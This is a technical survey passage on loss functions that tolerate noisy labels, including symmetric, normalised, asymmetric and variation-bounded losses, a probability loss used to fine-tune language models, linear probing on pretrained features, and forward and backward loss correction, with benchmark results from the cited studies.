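Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed symmetric cross-entropy in 2019. The name refers to swapping the prediction and the label, and the result is not a symmetric loss in the sense of the 2017 theorem. Cross-entropy multiplies each entry of the one-hot label by −log u_i. The reversed term multiplies each u_i by minus the logarithm of the label's entry. That entry is 0 for every wrong class, and since log 0 is infinite, the method replaces it with a constant, usually −4. The reversed term is then 4(1 − u_y), or twice MAE, and the whole loss is

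−α log u_y + 4β(1 − u_y)

The gradient is (α + 4βu_y) times the difference between u and the one-hot label. Even when the network gives a label almost no probability, the example keeps a fraction α of the weight it would have under cross-entropy. This helps the network keep learning, but it also means the network learns from wrong labels. The loss is unbounded, so the bound that covers generalised cross-entropy provides no guarantee for it at any noise rate.

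α and β determine how far the loss departs from cross-entropy. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is α = 0.1 and β = 1, where the MAE part dominates except at very low probabilities. The usual setting for CIFAR-100 is α = 6 and β = 0.1, which keeps the multiplier between 6 and 6.4. The loss is then almost exactly six times cross-entropy, so its results on CIFAR-100 are almost the same as those of cross-entropy, with or without noise.

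### Normalised losses and their partners

In 2020, Xingjun Ma and colleagues found a way to make any positive loss symmetric, which is to divide it by its sum over all K labels:

L(u, y)/(L(u, 1) + … + L(u, K))

These ratios add up to 1 over the K possible labels for any prediction, so the 2017 theorem applies in full. For example, if u = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), normalised cross-entropy is 0.08 for label 1, 0.38 for label 2 and 0.54 for label 3.

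Like MAE, the normalised losses underfit. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 75.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.0% on CIFAR-100 for networks trained on clean labels with normalised cross-entropy, compared with 90.5% and 70.9% for ordinary cross-entropy. One reason, suggested by the formula, is that training can lower the ratio by raising the denominator instead of fitting the label. If the prediction changes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), the probability of label 1 stays at 0.7, but its normalised loss falls by about half.

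Ma and colleagues therefore added a second symmetric loss, usually MAE. A weighted sum of symmetric losses is still symmetric, so the combination keeps the full guarantee. Training with both losses also works much better than training with either alone. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped between similar classes, Jialiang Wang and colleagues got 57.9% accuracy with MAE, 65.3% with normalised cross-entropy and 77.9% with the two together. On clean CIFAR-100, the combination reached 68.1%.

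It is less clear why normalised cross-entropy and MAE work well together. Ma and colleagues recommend combining an active loss, which only raises the probability of the labelled class, with a passive loss, which also explicitly lowers the others. But this classification depends on how the formula is written. MAE counts as passive because it sums differences over all classes, yet the sum simplifies to 2 − 2u_y, which contains only the probability of the labelled class. And when Jialiang Wang and colleagues paired MAE with a different active loss, accuracy on the same noisy labels was only 57.8%, no better than with MAE alone. Normalised cross-entropy therefore seems to help in a way that the two categories don't explain.

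### Asymmetric losses

A weaker condition than symmetry can be enough for noise tolerance. In 2021, Xiong Zhou and colleagues considered an input whose recorded label is class i with probability w_i, and where one class, t, is more likely than any other. They call a loss asymmetric if its expected value

w_1 L(u, 1) + … + w_K L(u, K)

is lowest when the model gives class t a probability of 1. The term has nothing to do with asymmetric noise. MAE meets the condition. Cross-entropy fails it, because its best prediction is u = w.

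If the true class is the most common label at every input, and the model class contains a classifier that is correct and fully confident everywhere, then that classifier has the lowest possible noisy risk under an asymmetric loss. This holds even if the noise is uneven and depends on the input. On Long and Servedio's four points, a linear classifier can come arbitrarily close to this ideal by increasing its weights in the right direction, so an asymmetric loss avoids the errors that the logistic loss makes there.

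The guarantee does not hold if no classifier in the model class is close to perfect. Even under symmetric noise, the loss may then rank two classifiers differently on clean and noisy labels, which a symmetric loss never does. Theorems 2 and 3 of the 2017 paper also required a clean risk of zero, but only for uneven noise.

### The variation ratio

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Jialiang Wang, Xiong Zhou and others, 2025) gives a simple recipe for building asymmetric losses, which Zhou and colleagues' earlier work lacked. For a loss that depends only on u_y, it defines the variation ratio v as the loss's steepest slope divided by its gentlest slope, as u_y runs from 0 to 1. MAE is a straight line in u_y, so its ratio is 1. For exp(−u_y) the ratio is 2.72, and for cross-entropy it is infinite.

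They proved that a loss is asymmetric if v is no larger than w_t/w_i for every other class i. Moving a little probability from class i to class t lowers the loss for label t by at least the gentlest slope times the amount moved, and raises the loss for label i by at most the steepest slope times that amount. Since v is the ratio of the steepest slope to the gentlest, if v ≤ w_t/w_i, the decrease weighted by w_t is at least as large as the increase weighted by w_i, and the total weighted loss does not rise.

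With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the true class has 20% of the labels and each wrong class 8.9%, so v can be as high as 2.25. With 40% noise it can be 13.5. One of their losses adds a positive constant a inside the logarithm:

−log(u_y + a)

Its ratio is (1 + a)/a, so a must be at least 0.8 at the higher noise rate and 0.08 at the lower one. This small change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise from 58.5% with cross-entropy to 87.3%.

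The ratio also limits the damage when the loss isn't fully tolerant. After rescaling so that the gentlest slope is 1, the loss's sum over the labels varies by at most v − 1, so the earlier bound on the noisy minimiser's excess clean risk under symmetric noise becomes

(v − 1) × η/((1 − η)K − 1)

With ten classes, the factor multiplying v − 1 is 0.08 at 40% noise and 0.8 at 80%. The bound for uneven noise is much looser. If half of the classes each have 40% of their labels changed to one similar class, the bound allows an excess of 5(v − 1). Even for a = 4, where v is only 1.25, this is 1.25, more than the whole range of the rescaled loss.

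The researchers did not always follow their own condition. For CIFAR-100 they used a = 0.4, which gives v = 3.5. When 40% of a class's labels go to one other class, the condition requires v to be at most 1.5. At this noise level, a model that can output any probabilities would give the true class 0.68 instead of 1 with a = 0.4. It would still predict the right class, but the loss no longer has the guarantee.

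*Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* takes squared error as its starting point. It multiplies the one-hot label by a number a ≥ 1 before computing the error:

(1/K) × ‖a × (one-hot label) − u‖²

Expanding the square gives (a × MAE + ‖u‖²)/K plus a constant, so a larger a brings the loss closer to MAE. In simplified form, the paper's theorem requires a to be at least 1 divided by the true class's lead, which is its share of the labels minus the share of the most common wrong class. For ten classes with 80% symmetric noise, the lead is 0.11, so a must be at least 9.

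On its own, this loss reached 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that noise rate, about 20 points more than MAE. When 40% of labels were moved between similar classes, it reached only 58.1%, about the same as MAE, even though any a of 5 or more meets the condition for that noise. Adding normalised cross-entropy raised accuracy under this second kind of noise to 79.5% but made almost no difference under symmetric noise. A trained network's accuracy therefore depends on many factors that the guarantee does not cover.

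### Subtracting the average

Lemire Paquin and colleagues make a loss symmetric by subtracting its average over the K labels, whereas normalisation uses division. The subtraction leaves only the loss's symmetric part. Applied to cross-entropy, it gives the unhinged loss for K classes, which is the average of all the scores minus the score of the labelled class. They proved that this is the only convex loss, apart from rescaling and added constants, among the non-trivial symmetric losses that treat all classes alike and never increase when the labelled class's score goes up. As with two classes, a convex symmetric loss must also be concave, and is therefore linear in the scores. Treating all classes alike then fixes the coefficients. The other losses in this group, including MAE, are therefore non-convex in the scores.

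At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the gradient of any differentiable symmetric loss with the same properties is either zero or points in the same direction as the unhinged loss's gradient. Cross-entropy's gradient also points in this direction, so the losses differ only in the size of the first step, which is small for MAE when there are many classes.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues built two families of losses that run from the unhinged loss, which resists noise by giving more influence to correctly classified examples, to MAE, which gives less to badly misclassified ones. Applying the subtraction to generalised cross-entropy gives the first, with the unhinged loss near q = 0 and MAE at q = 1. The second, which they call α-MAE, mixes the two directly:

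(1 − α) × (unhinged loss) + αK(1 − u_y)

Both families are exactly symmetric for every setting, so they keep the full guarantee of the 2017 theorem. The first family is bounded below for every q above 0, but α-MAE is bounded below only when α = 1. To stop the scores growing without bound, the researchers usually rescaled each score vector to length 1. They did not do this for the competing losses, so their comparisons test the combined effect of the loss and the rescaling.

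On CIFAR-100, where MAE barely learns, α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy with clean labels and 56.4% with 60% symmetric noise. An exactly symmetric loss can therefore learn 100 classes, and MAE's difficulty comes from its gradient, not from symmetry itself.

### Building from functions of one variable

Peng Hu and Jianwei Ma reached a closely related formula in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026). They give two ways to build a loss for K classes from a decreasing function of a single probability. One takes the function's value for the labelled class and subtracts the sum of its values for the other classes, multiplied by a. They prove that this loss is symmetric when a = 1/(K − 1). It then equals, up to a constant factor, the value for the labelled class minus the average over all classes. The robust log loss that Patel and Sastry used in their memorisation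 experiments also has this form, built from −log(u_y + α).

The other construction compares the labelled class with each of the other classes. It applies a two-class loss to the ratio u_y/(u_y + u_i) for each pair and averages the results. Since this ratio equals 1/(1 + exp(−(z_y − z_i))), each comparison is an ordinary two-class problem whose margin is the difference between two scores. The average is symmetric exactly when the two-class loss is, so the 2014 condition applies here too. If the two-class loss is linear in the margin, the construction again gives the unhinged loss for K classes.

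Hu and Ma combined the two constructions to counter overfitting, which they had seen late in training with two earlier robust losses: generalised cross-entropy, and normalised cross-entropy paired with an asymmetric loss. The paired loss overfitted despite its proof of noise tolerance because the proof covers only the risk.

They suggest that when a network memorises a wrong label, the probabilities of unrelated classes also tend to rise, and that pairwise comparisons penalise this. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the combination did better on human labels than either part alone. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels changed to a similar class, one version reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 41.8% for cross-entropy and 56.7% for the 2025 joint asymmetric loss.

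### Results on one network

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* compares many of these losses on CIFAR-10 with the same 8-layer network, trained for 120 epochs. The human labels are the noisiest set that Wei and colleagues collected, with 40% wrong. The study did not include MAE, so the MAE row comes from Jialiang Wang and colleagues, who used the same kind of network. All figures are test accuracies at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

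| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 58.5% | 19.0% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| MAE | – | 82.0% | 44.5% | 57.9% | – |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.9 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 42.7% | 69.1% | 77.8% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.5% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Normalised cross-entropy + MAE | 91.2% | 85.8% | 54.0% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
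| Normalised cross-entropy + −log(u_y + a) | 91.8% | 87.7% | 64.5% | 79.2% | 81.3% |

The newer losses no longer reduce accuracy on clean labels, which was the original complaint about MAE. Their advantage over cross-entropy is largest under symmetric noise and still large on human labels, at up to 19 points. When the errors go to similar classes, the two pairs beat cross-entropy by only 4 to 6 points, and generalised cross-entropy does worse than cross-entropy.

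All of these losses give lower accuracy on CIFAR-100. With human labels, cross-entropy reached 49.3%, generalised cross-entropy 50.1% and the pair in the last row 57.4%. On Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the same pair reached 70.1% and cross-entropy 68.1%. The Clothing1M runs started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the choice of loss may have had less effect.

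### How much depends on tuning

Lemire Paquin and colleagues also trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, but tuned the penalty on large weights separately for each loss. At 40% symmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 69.7%, compared with 58.5% in the other study, while generalised cross-entropy reached 74.3%, compared with 83.7%. Generalised cross-entropy therefore led by 5 points here and by 25 in the other study.

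The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the loss. In their main experiments, Lemire Paquin and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, as earlier studies had done. They then repeated the CIFAR-100 experiments with a constant rate that dropped to a tenth of its value for the last 5% of training.

| Loss | 60% symmetric, gradual | 60% symmetric, late drop | 40% asymmetric, gradual | 40% asymmetric, late drop |
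|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.0% | 35.6% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 46.3% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.0% |
| Unhinged | 44.5% | 58.3% | 42.6% | 64.8% |
| α-MAE | 56.4% | 57.7% | 42.0% | 65.0% |

At 60% symmetric noise, α-MAE beat the 2018 loss by 10 points with the gradual schedule but was slightly behind it with the late drop. Under asymmetric noise, the unhinged loss and α-MAE went from below cross-entropy to about 16 points above it.

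Baseline results on real data also differ between papers. WebVision is a collection of images from web searches, and studies usually train a 50-layer network on its first 50 classes. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* lists 59.4% accuracy for generalised cross-entropy, a figure taken from an earlier paper, and 69.7% for its own best loss. Hu and Ma got 69.9% with generalised cross-entropy in their own run. A better run of this 2018 loss can therefore account for most of the apparent progress on the benchmark since then.

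Most of the newer losses have two or more hyperparameters, and the usual values differ between datasets. Tuning them for each kind of noise raised Hu and Ma's results on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise by about 3 points. Someone with real data seldom knows the kind of noise and may have no clean labels to tune on. Lemire Paquin and colleagues came closer to that situation by choosing their hyperparameters on a tenth of the training data with 80% symmetric noise and using them for every other kind of noise.

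### Fine-tuning language models on probability

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model further on example answers. Predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, is classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the usual loss as cross-entropy against a one-hot vector for each token of the example answer. Replacing the negative log-probability of that token with its negative probability gives half of MAE, up to an additive constant.

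In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived this loss from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. They rewrote the gradient of cross-entropy as that of a reward for matching the example, divided by the probability of the match, so the least likely tokens get the largest rewards. To cancel the division, they multiplied each token's cross-entropy by the model's current probability for that token and treated the multiplier as a constant. The resulting gradient is u_y times that of cross-entropy, or half that of MAE.

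They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of competition and course problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with cross-entropy and to 37.2% with the new method. For Llama 3.2 3B, which is weaker at mathematics, it rose from 1.2% to 3.2% with cross-entropy and to 4.7% with the new method.

Part of this gain may have little to do with noise. Wu and colleagues sampled each answer at a temperature of 1, so the model picked tokens in proportion to its predicted probabilities. MAE moves probability to the most likely token, so a model trained with it makes fewer unlikely choices when sampled this way, even if it ranks the tokens the same. Comparing the two models when both always choose their most likely token would separate the two effects.

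In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the best loss depends on how well the model predicts the training answers before fine-tuning. Their losses, (1 − u_y^α)/α, have the same formula as generalised cross-entropy, but they also try values of α above 1. The table gives the average probability of the example tokens before fine-tuning and the accuracy afterwards. The puzzles use words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, which the researchers assume were absent from the models' earlier training.

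| Task and model | Average probability before | Cross-entropy | Probability loss (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.5 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |
| Puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.01 | 1.3% | 0% |

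The failure on the puzzles resembles MAE's failure on CIFAR-100. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a gradient of 0.99 under cross-entropy but only about 0.01 under the probability loss, so the model hardly starts to learn. In mathematics, most tokens are already likely, and the loss mainly removes the influence of the few unlikely ones. Ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 and using cross-entropy for the rest worked about as well, reaching 38.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

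Li and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. The probability loss did better on programming, and cross-entropy did better on instructions in languages with little training data. In general instruction-following, cross-entropy did better with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the probability loss did better with a 14-billion-parameter model.

They describe the unlikely tokens as noise for a strong model, but an unlikely token need not be wrong, because a correct solution can begin in many ways and the example shows only one. Their theorem covers only the start of training in a simplified setting. For a strong model, it favours the probability loss only if a high enough share of the tokens is actually wrong.

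Yu, Liang and colleagues (October 2026) report another exception in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, where they fine-tuned models on step-by-step solutions written by another model. The probability loss did better than cross-entropy when the solutions were simple, but fell behind as they became longer and more complex. The researchers used the same learning rate for both losses without tuning it for each, so a different rate might change when cross-entropy overtakes the probability loss.

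Yu and colleagues also trained models only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In mathematics, these models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct solutions. If the probability loss succeeded because it tolerates errors, switching from correct to wrong solutions should have reduced its accuracy less than it did for cross-entropy. On three broader tests of knowledge, science and programming, the switch raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 37.3% to 38.9% with cross-entropy and lowered it from 37.8% to 36.8% with the probability loss. These differences are small, and a solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of reasonable tokens, so this kind of error differs from a randomly flipped label.

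## Whether the loss is to blame: flexible models and the case for ignoring the noise

Cross-entropy is noise-tolerant too if the model is flexible enough. Under symmetric noise below 1 − 1/K, a model that can output the noisy class probabilities predicts the right class whether it is trained with cross-entropy or mean absolute error (MAE). Some researchers therefore blame the model for cross-entropy's failures, or recommend training a simple classifier as if all labels were correct. On good pre-trained features, this works about as well as training with MAE. But flexibility also lets a large network memorise wrong labels, so cross-entropy usually needs regularisation or early stopping.

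### Which models make cross-entropy tolerant

According to *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, a loss is noise-tolerant if minimising it on clean data and on noisy data gives classifiers that predict the same classes. Under symmetric noise, the true probabilities p and the noisy probabilities q have the same most probable class, so cross-entropy meets this definition if the model class contains both p and q, while MAE meets it in every model class.

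A model that fits the clean data perfectly may still be unable to output q. Suppose that the true probability of class +1 is exactly what logistic regression assumes, 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). With 10% of labels flipped, the probability of a recorded +1 is

0.1 + 0.8/(1 + exp(−w·x))

This curve stays between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas the output of a logistic regression approaches 0 and 1 far from the boundary. A network with enough hidden units can flatten its scores there and fit the curve closely.

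A flexible model doesn't have to match q exactly. If its noisy cross-entropy is within E of the lowest possible, the bound by Mao and colleagues puts its error rate on noisy labels within √(2E) of the lowest possible. Dividing √(2E) by the slope from the 2017 theorem, 1 − ηK/(K − 1), bounds the excess error on clean labels, because the slope applies to error rates whatever loss the model was trained with. For ten classes and 40% noise, E must be at most 0.000015 to guarantee an error rate on clean labels within one percentage point of the lowest possible. If the training labels were clean, E could be as high as 0.00005.

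### Long and Servedio's data with a richer model

*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), a later version of *What killed the Convex Booster?*, traces the failure Long and Servedio found to the linear model. It starts from an apparent paradox. The logistic loss is lowest when each prediction matches the probability of the recorded label. On Long and Servedio's four points with 10% of labels flipped, such predictions classify every point correctly, yet the linear classifier with the lowest logistic loss gets half of them wrong.

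To find the cause, they first tried losses that treat the two classes differently, which Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover. They proved that linear classifiers can still fail with these losses. With enough noise, some of the losses lead to error rates above 50%.

They then changed the model, using a boosting algorithm called ModaBoost. It follows the same general scheme as the algorithms in Long and Servedio's theorem but can build several kinds of classifier. In each round it chooses a region of the input space, fits a simple classifier there and adds the result to the scores in that region. ModaBoost builds a linear classifier and fails on the four points if the region is always the whole space, but it succeeds if the regions are the leaves of a decision tree.

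The tree needs only one round. Its root gives every input the same score, so the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of +1 labels, 0.9. The average noisy loss is then 0.325, compared with 0.541 for the best linear classifier. The tree makes no errors because it minimises the same loss more fully.

This dataset is an easy test for a richer model, because all four points belong to one class. Adding an intercept to the linear classifier would also let it predict 0.9 everywhere. Adding a mirror image of each point, at −x with the label −1, rules this out. By symmetry, the best intercept is then zero, and the linear classifier again gets half the points wrong. A tree with a single split at x_1 = 0 predicts 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other, and classifies every point correctly.

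The same argument works for any tree with enough data in each leaf. If a share s of the true labels in a leaf are +1, the share of recorded labels that are +1 is η + (1 − 2η)s. For η below 1/2, that share is above one half exactly when s is, so the noise doesn't change the leaf's prediction.

Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover the whole domain, which leaves out the problem of small samples. Suppose every leaf contains examples of only one true class and 30% of labels are wrong. With three examples per leaf, the majority label is wrong in 22% of leaves. With one example per leaf, the tree has memorised the training set, and 30% of its leaves are wrong.

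They also warn against attributing the failure to the model alone, since it requires a particular combination of loss, algorithm and model. Someone who needs a linear classifier because it is easy to interpret may have to change the loss instead. On the original four points, changing either the model or the loss is enough, because a linear model trained with the unhinged loss also classifies them correctly.

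### How much signal the noise leaves

With a flexible model, the question is how much the noisy labels reveal about the most likely true class. Zhu and colleagues, in *Label Noise*, measure this with what they call relative signal strength. At a given input, take the probability of the most common recorded label minus that of some class j. Divide this by the corresponding difference for the true probabilities:

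(max q − q_j)/(max p − p_j)

The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios over all classes j, with 0/0 counted as infinite.

In their first example, the input certainly belongs to class 2, so p = (0, 1, 0), and the noisy probabilities are q = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3 for class 1 and (0.6 − 0.1)/1 = 0.5 for class 3. The relative signal strength is the smaller of these, 0.3. Class 2 is still the most probable label under the noise, but its lead over class 1 has shrunk from 1 to 0.3.

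If the most common recorded label is not a most likely true class, the relative signal strength is zero. This happens in the earlier example, where annotators mislabel 30% of class 1 and none of class 2. There p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.42, 0.58), so the ratio for class 2 is 0/0.2 = 0.

Relative signal strength ignores changes that don't threaten the top class. For p = (0.05, 0.7, 0.25), the noisy probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) are much closer to p than (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) by the distance that cross-entropy minimises, but the closer probabilities have a slightly lower relative signal strength, 0.67 compared with 0.69.

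Under symmetric noise, every q_i equals (1 − ηK/(K − 1))p_i plus the same constant. The constant cancels when one class's probability is subtracted from another's, so

max q − q_j = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (max p − p_j)

Every ratio that isn't 0/0 therefore equals the slope in the 2017 theorem, whatever the true probabilities are.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the most likely class for every p. The noise rate may vary between inputs, but at each input it must be the same for every true class and below 1 − 1/K, with errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. With any other pattern, the uneven errors put the wrong class ahead for some p close enough to a tie.

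### Limits for every method

Zhu and colleagues use this measure to ask how well any method could do. Suppose that the relative signal strength is above κ everywhere except on a fraction ε of inputs. For any learning method trained on n noisy examples, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess error is at least

(1 − 1/K)ε + a term of the order of 1/(κ√n)

The first term comes from inputs whose recorded label is always 1, whatever their true class. The data then contain no information about the true class, so if all K classes are equally plausible, every method errs with probability 1 − 1/K, however much data it has. The second term comes from inputs where two recorded labels are almost equally common. A limited sample may not show which is more common, and choosing the wrong one adds about 1/κ times as much error on clean labels as on noisy ones.

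They then consider a method that ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy training labels. If the model class contains the best classifier for noisy labels, the expected excess error on clean labels is at most

ε + a term of the order of √(V/n)/κ

apart from logarithmic factors. V is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes. The two bounds depend on ε, κ and n in nearly the same way, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

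The upper bound is useful mainly for how it scales. With 50,000 examples, ten classes and no noise, the explicit formula allows an excess error of 22 percentage points even for V = 1. For V = 100 it allows more than 100 points, so it doesn't constrain the error.

The lower bound also applies only to methods that use no further information about the noise. Someone who knows the flip probabilities can sometimes do better.

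These results don't show that cross-entropy is harmless. The upper bound applies to a method that minimises the 0–1 loss, which is symmetric. Under symmetric noise, the bound combines the 2017 theorem for that loss with a standard result for finite samples. Minimising the 0–1 loss is usually impractical, so in their main experiments Zhu and colleagues use logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy. Their bound doesn't cover this substitution, and Long and Servedio's data show that the substitution can fail with a linear model.

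### A linear classifier on pre-trained features

Zhu and colleagues accept that a large network trained directly on noisy labels often overfits. They recommend taking features from a network that was not trained on those labels, then fitting a simple classifier to the features while ignoring the noise. Their best features come from DINOv2, a large image model trained on unlabelled pictures through self-supervised learning.

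They tested this on the human labels collected by Wei and colleagues and chose the logistic regression's settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels. The table compares it with published results for two specialised methods for noisy labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.7% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
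| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear, features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.8% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Linear, raw pixels | 40.7% | 38.4% | 16.6% |

The linear classifier on DINOv2 features set a record on five of the six sets of human labels, three of which the table leaves out. But DINOv2 was trained on many more images than the other methods used. With features learned only from unlabelled CIFAR images, the linear classifier did worse than DivideMix. Much of its advantage therefore came from the quality of the features.

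Human noise at a 40% rate still lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.7 points on CIFAR-100. With clean labels, the same classifier reached 99.3% and 92.9%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of CIFAR-10 inputs have a relative signal strength of zero under these noisy labels, which is close to the 4.3% error rate. This agreement is weak evidence because they estimated signal strength with linear classifiers on the same features.

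Symmetric noise did much less harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 99.1% at 40% noise, 99.0% at 60% and 95.5% at 80%. It dropped to 10.1% at the 90% threshold and to below 1% at 95%, as expected when the true class is the least common label.

They also compared losses on the DINOv2 features:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% human noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% human noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
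| Cross-entropy | 99.3% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 83.2% |
| MAE | 99.3% | 95.6% | 90.7% | 82.6% |
| Sigmoid | 99.3% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 82.0% |

With noisy labels, no robust loss beat cross-entropy by more than one point in this table. Models trained with MAE also learned 100 classes without much trouble, although they had barely learned them when the whole network was trained from scratch. Good features therefore seem to remove much of the difficulty for both cross-entropy and MAE.

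### When fixed features are not enough

A linear classifier can still overfit if it has many features and few examples. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained logistic regressions on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using fixed features from networks pretrained on ImageNet. With 1,280 features from EfficientNet-B0 and a default penalty on large weights, 40% symmetric noise reduced accuracy from 88.8% to 49.0%.

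To find the source of the overfitting, they sorted the directions in feature space by how much the images varied along them. The first 40 directions contained about 99% of the differences between class averages. Using only about the first 60 raised accuracy at 40% noise to 85.0%. The remaining directions contained little information about the classes, but they had helped the classifier fit wrong labels.

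Tuning the penalty worked slightly better, reaching 85.9%. Wang and Zhang fitted these classifiers to 4,000 images and used 1,000 clean labels to choose the penalty. Noisy labels would probably have been enough to choose it, because the improvement was so large. At 40% noise, a gain of 36 points on clean labels becomes an expected gain of 20 points on noisy ones, which is easy to detect with 1,000 examples.

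This success doesn't settle whether the loss matters. Van Rooyen and colleagues showed that, for two classes, strong regularisation makes the logistic loss behave like the unhinged loss, which is symmetric. A larger penalty may help by limiting the model's ability to fit wrong labels, by bringing cross-entropy closer to a symmetric loss, or both.

Li and Wang (2026) ran a harder test on medical images in *Beyond Small-Loss*, using fixed DINOv2 features to classify skin lesions into eight categories, one of which had 54 times as many images as the rarest. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight. They trained a small network using cross-entropy weighted to favour rare categories, and stopped training early. Its balanced accuracy still fell from 68.4% with clean labels to 45.4% with 40% symmetric noise. A linear classifier fell from 62.2% to 40.9%.

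The imbalance makes symmetric noise especially damaging for rare categories. The rarest has 239 of the 25,331 images. If 40% of labels move to a random wrong category, about 143 of those images keep their correct label, while about 1,430 images from other categories are mislabeled as the rarest one. Within each category, the true label is still the most common, but the rarest category has few correctly labeled examples to learn from.

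In this test, early-learning regularisation, a method for noisy labels that penalises a network for moving away from its early predictions, reached 55.6%, much better than ignoring the noise. But when the noise moved labels to similar categories, it reached 53.3% at 40% noise, about the same as cross-entropy's 53.6%. Such methods can also do worse than ignoring the noise. Co-Teaching reached only 35.1% and never recognised three of the rare categories.

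Ignoring the noise lowered accuracy less in another test. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on a pre-trained model's intermediate features and tested them on data from a different domain. Accuracy was 83.2% when the classifiers trained directly on noisy labels, and 85.2% when the researchers separated out the noisy examples and used them without their labels.

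### Correcting the loss with flip probabilities

If the flip probabilities are known, one can keep cross-entropy and correct it. Natarajan and colleagues developed such a correction for two classes in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks with many classes in 2017. The correction has two versions, called backward and forward correction.

Backward correction, which robust DPO uses with a single flip rate, also works when the rates differ between classes. Suppose that 30% of class +1 labels and 10% of class −1 labels are flipped. Write ℓ_+ and ℓ_− for the model's losses on the labels +1 and −1. The corrected losses are

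recorded +1: (0.9ℓ_+ − 0.3ℓ_−)/0.6 = 1.5ℓ_+ − 0.5ℓ_−

recorded −1: (0.7ℓ_− − 0.1ℓ_+)/0.6 = 1.17ℓ_− − 0.17ℓ_+

The divisor is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the model gives class +1 a probability of 0.8, then ℓ_+ is 0.223 and ℓ_− is 1.609, and the corrected losses are −0.470 and 1.840. For an input of class +1, the average corrected loss over the noise is 0.7 × (−0.470) + 0.3 × 1.840 = 0.223, which is the loss on the clean label. The same check works for class −1.

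The noisy risk of the corrected loss therefore equals the clean risk for every classifier in any model class. On the three points from Manwani and Sastry's example, the minimiser would again be the threshold at 10.51.

However, the corrected loss for a recorded +1 falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in that label, because of the term −0.5ℓ_−. A network that memorises its training labels can therefore make its average loss arbitrarily low. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* lists backward correction among the losses that tend to overfit, though less severely than cross-entropy.

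Forward correction keeps the loss unchanged and applies the label noise to the model's prediction. If the model gives class +1 a probability u, the predicted probability of a recorded +1 is 0.7u + 0.1(1 − u). For u = 0.8 this is 0.58, and training applies cross-entropy to 0.58 instead of 0.8. A flexible model then minimises the risk by setting u to the true probability p. The model only needs to be able to output p, because the added step turns p into q, whereas ordinary cross-entropy needs a model that can output q itself.

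Forward correction can also recover the right class in the example with relative signal strength zero, where MAE and cross-entropy both fail. The recorded probability of class 1 there is 0.42, so forward correction solves 0.7u = 0.42, which gives u = 0.6.

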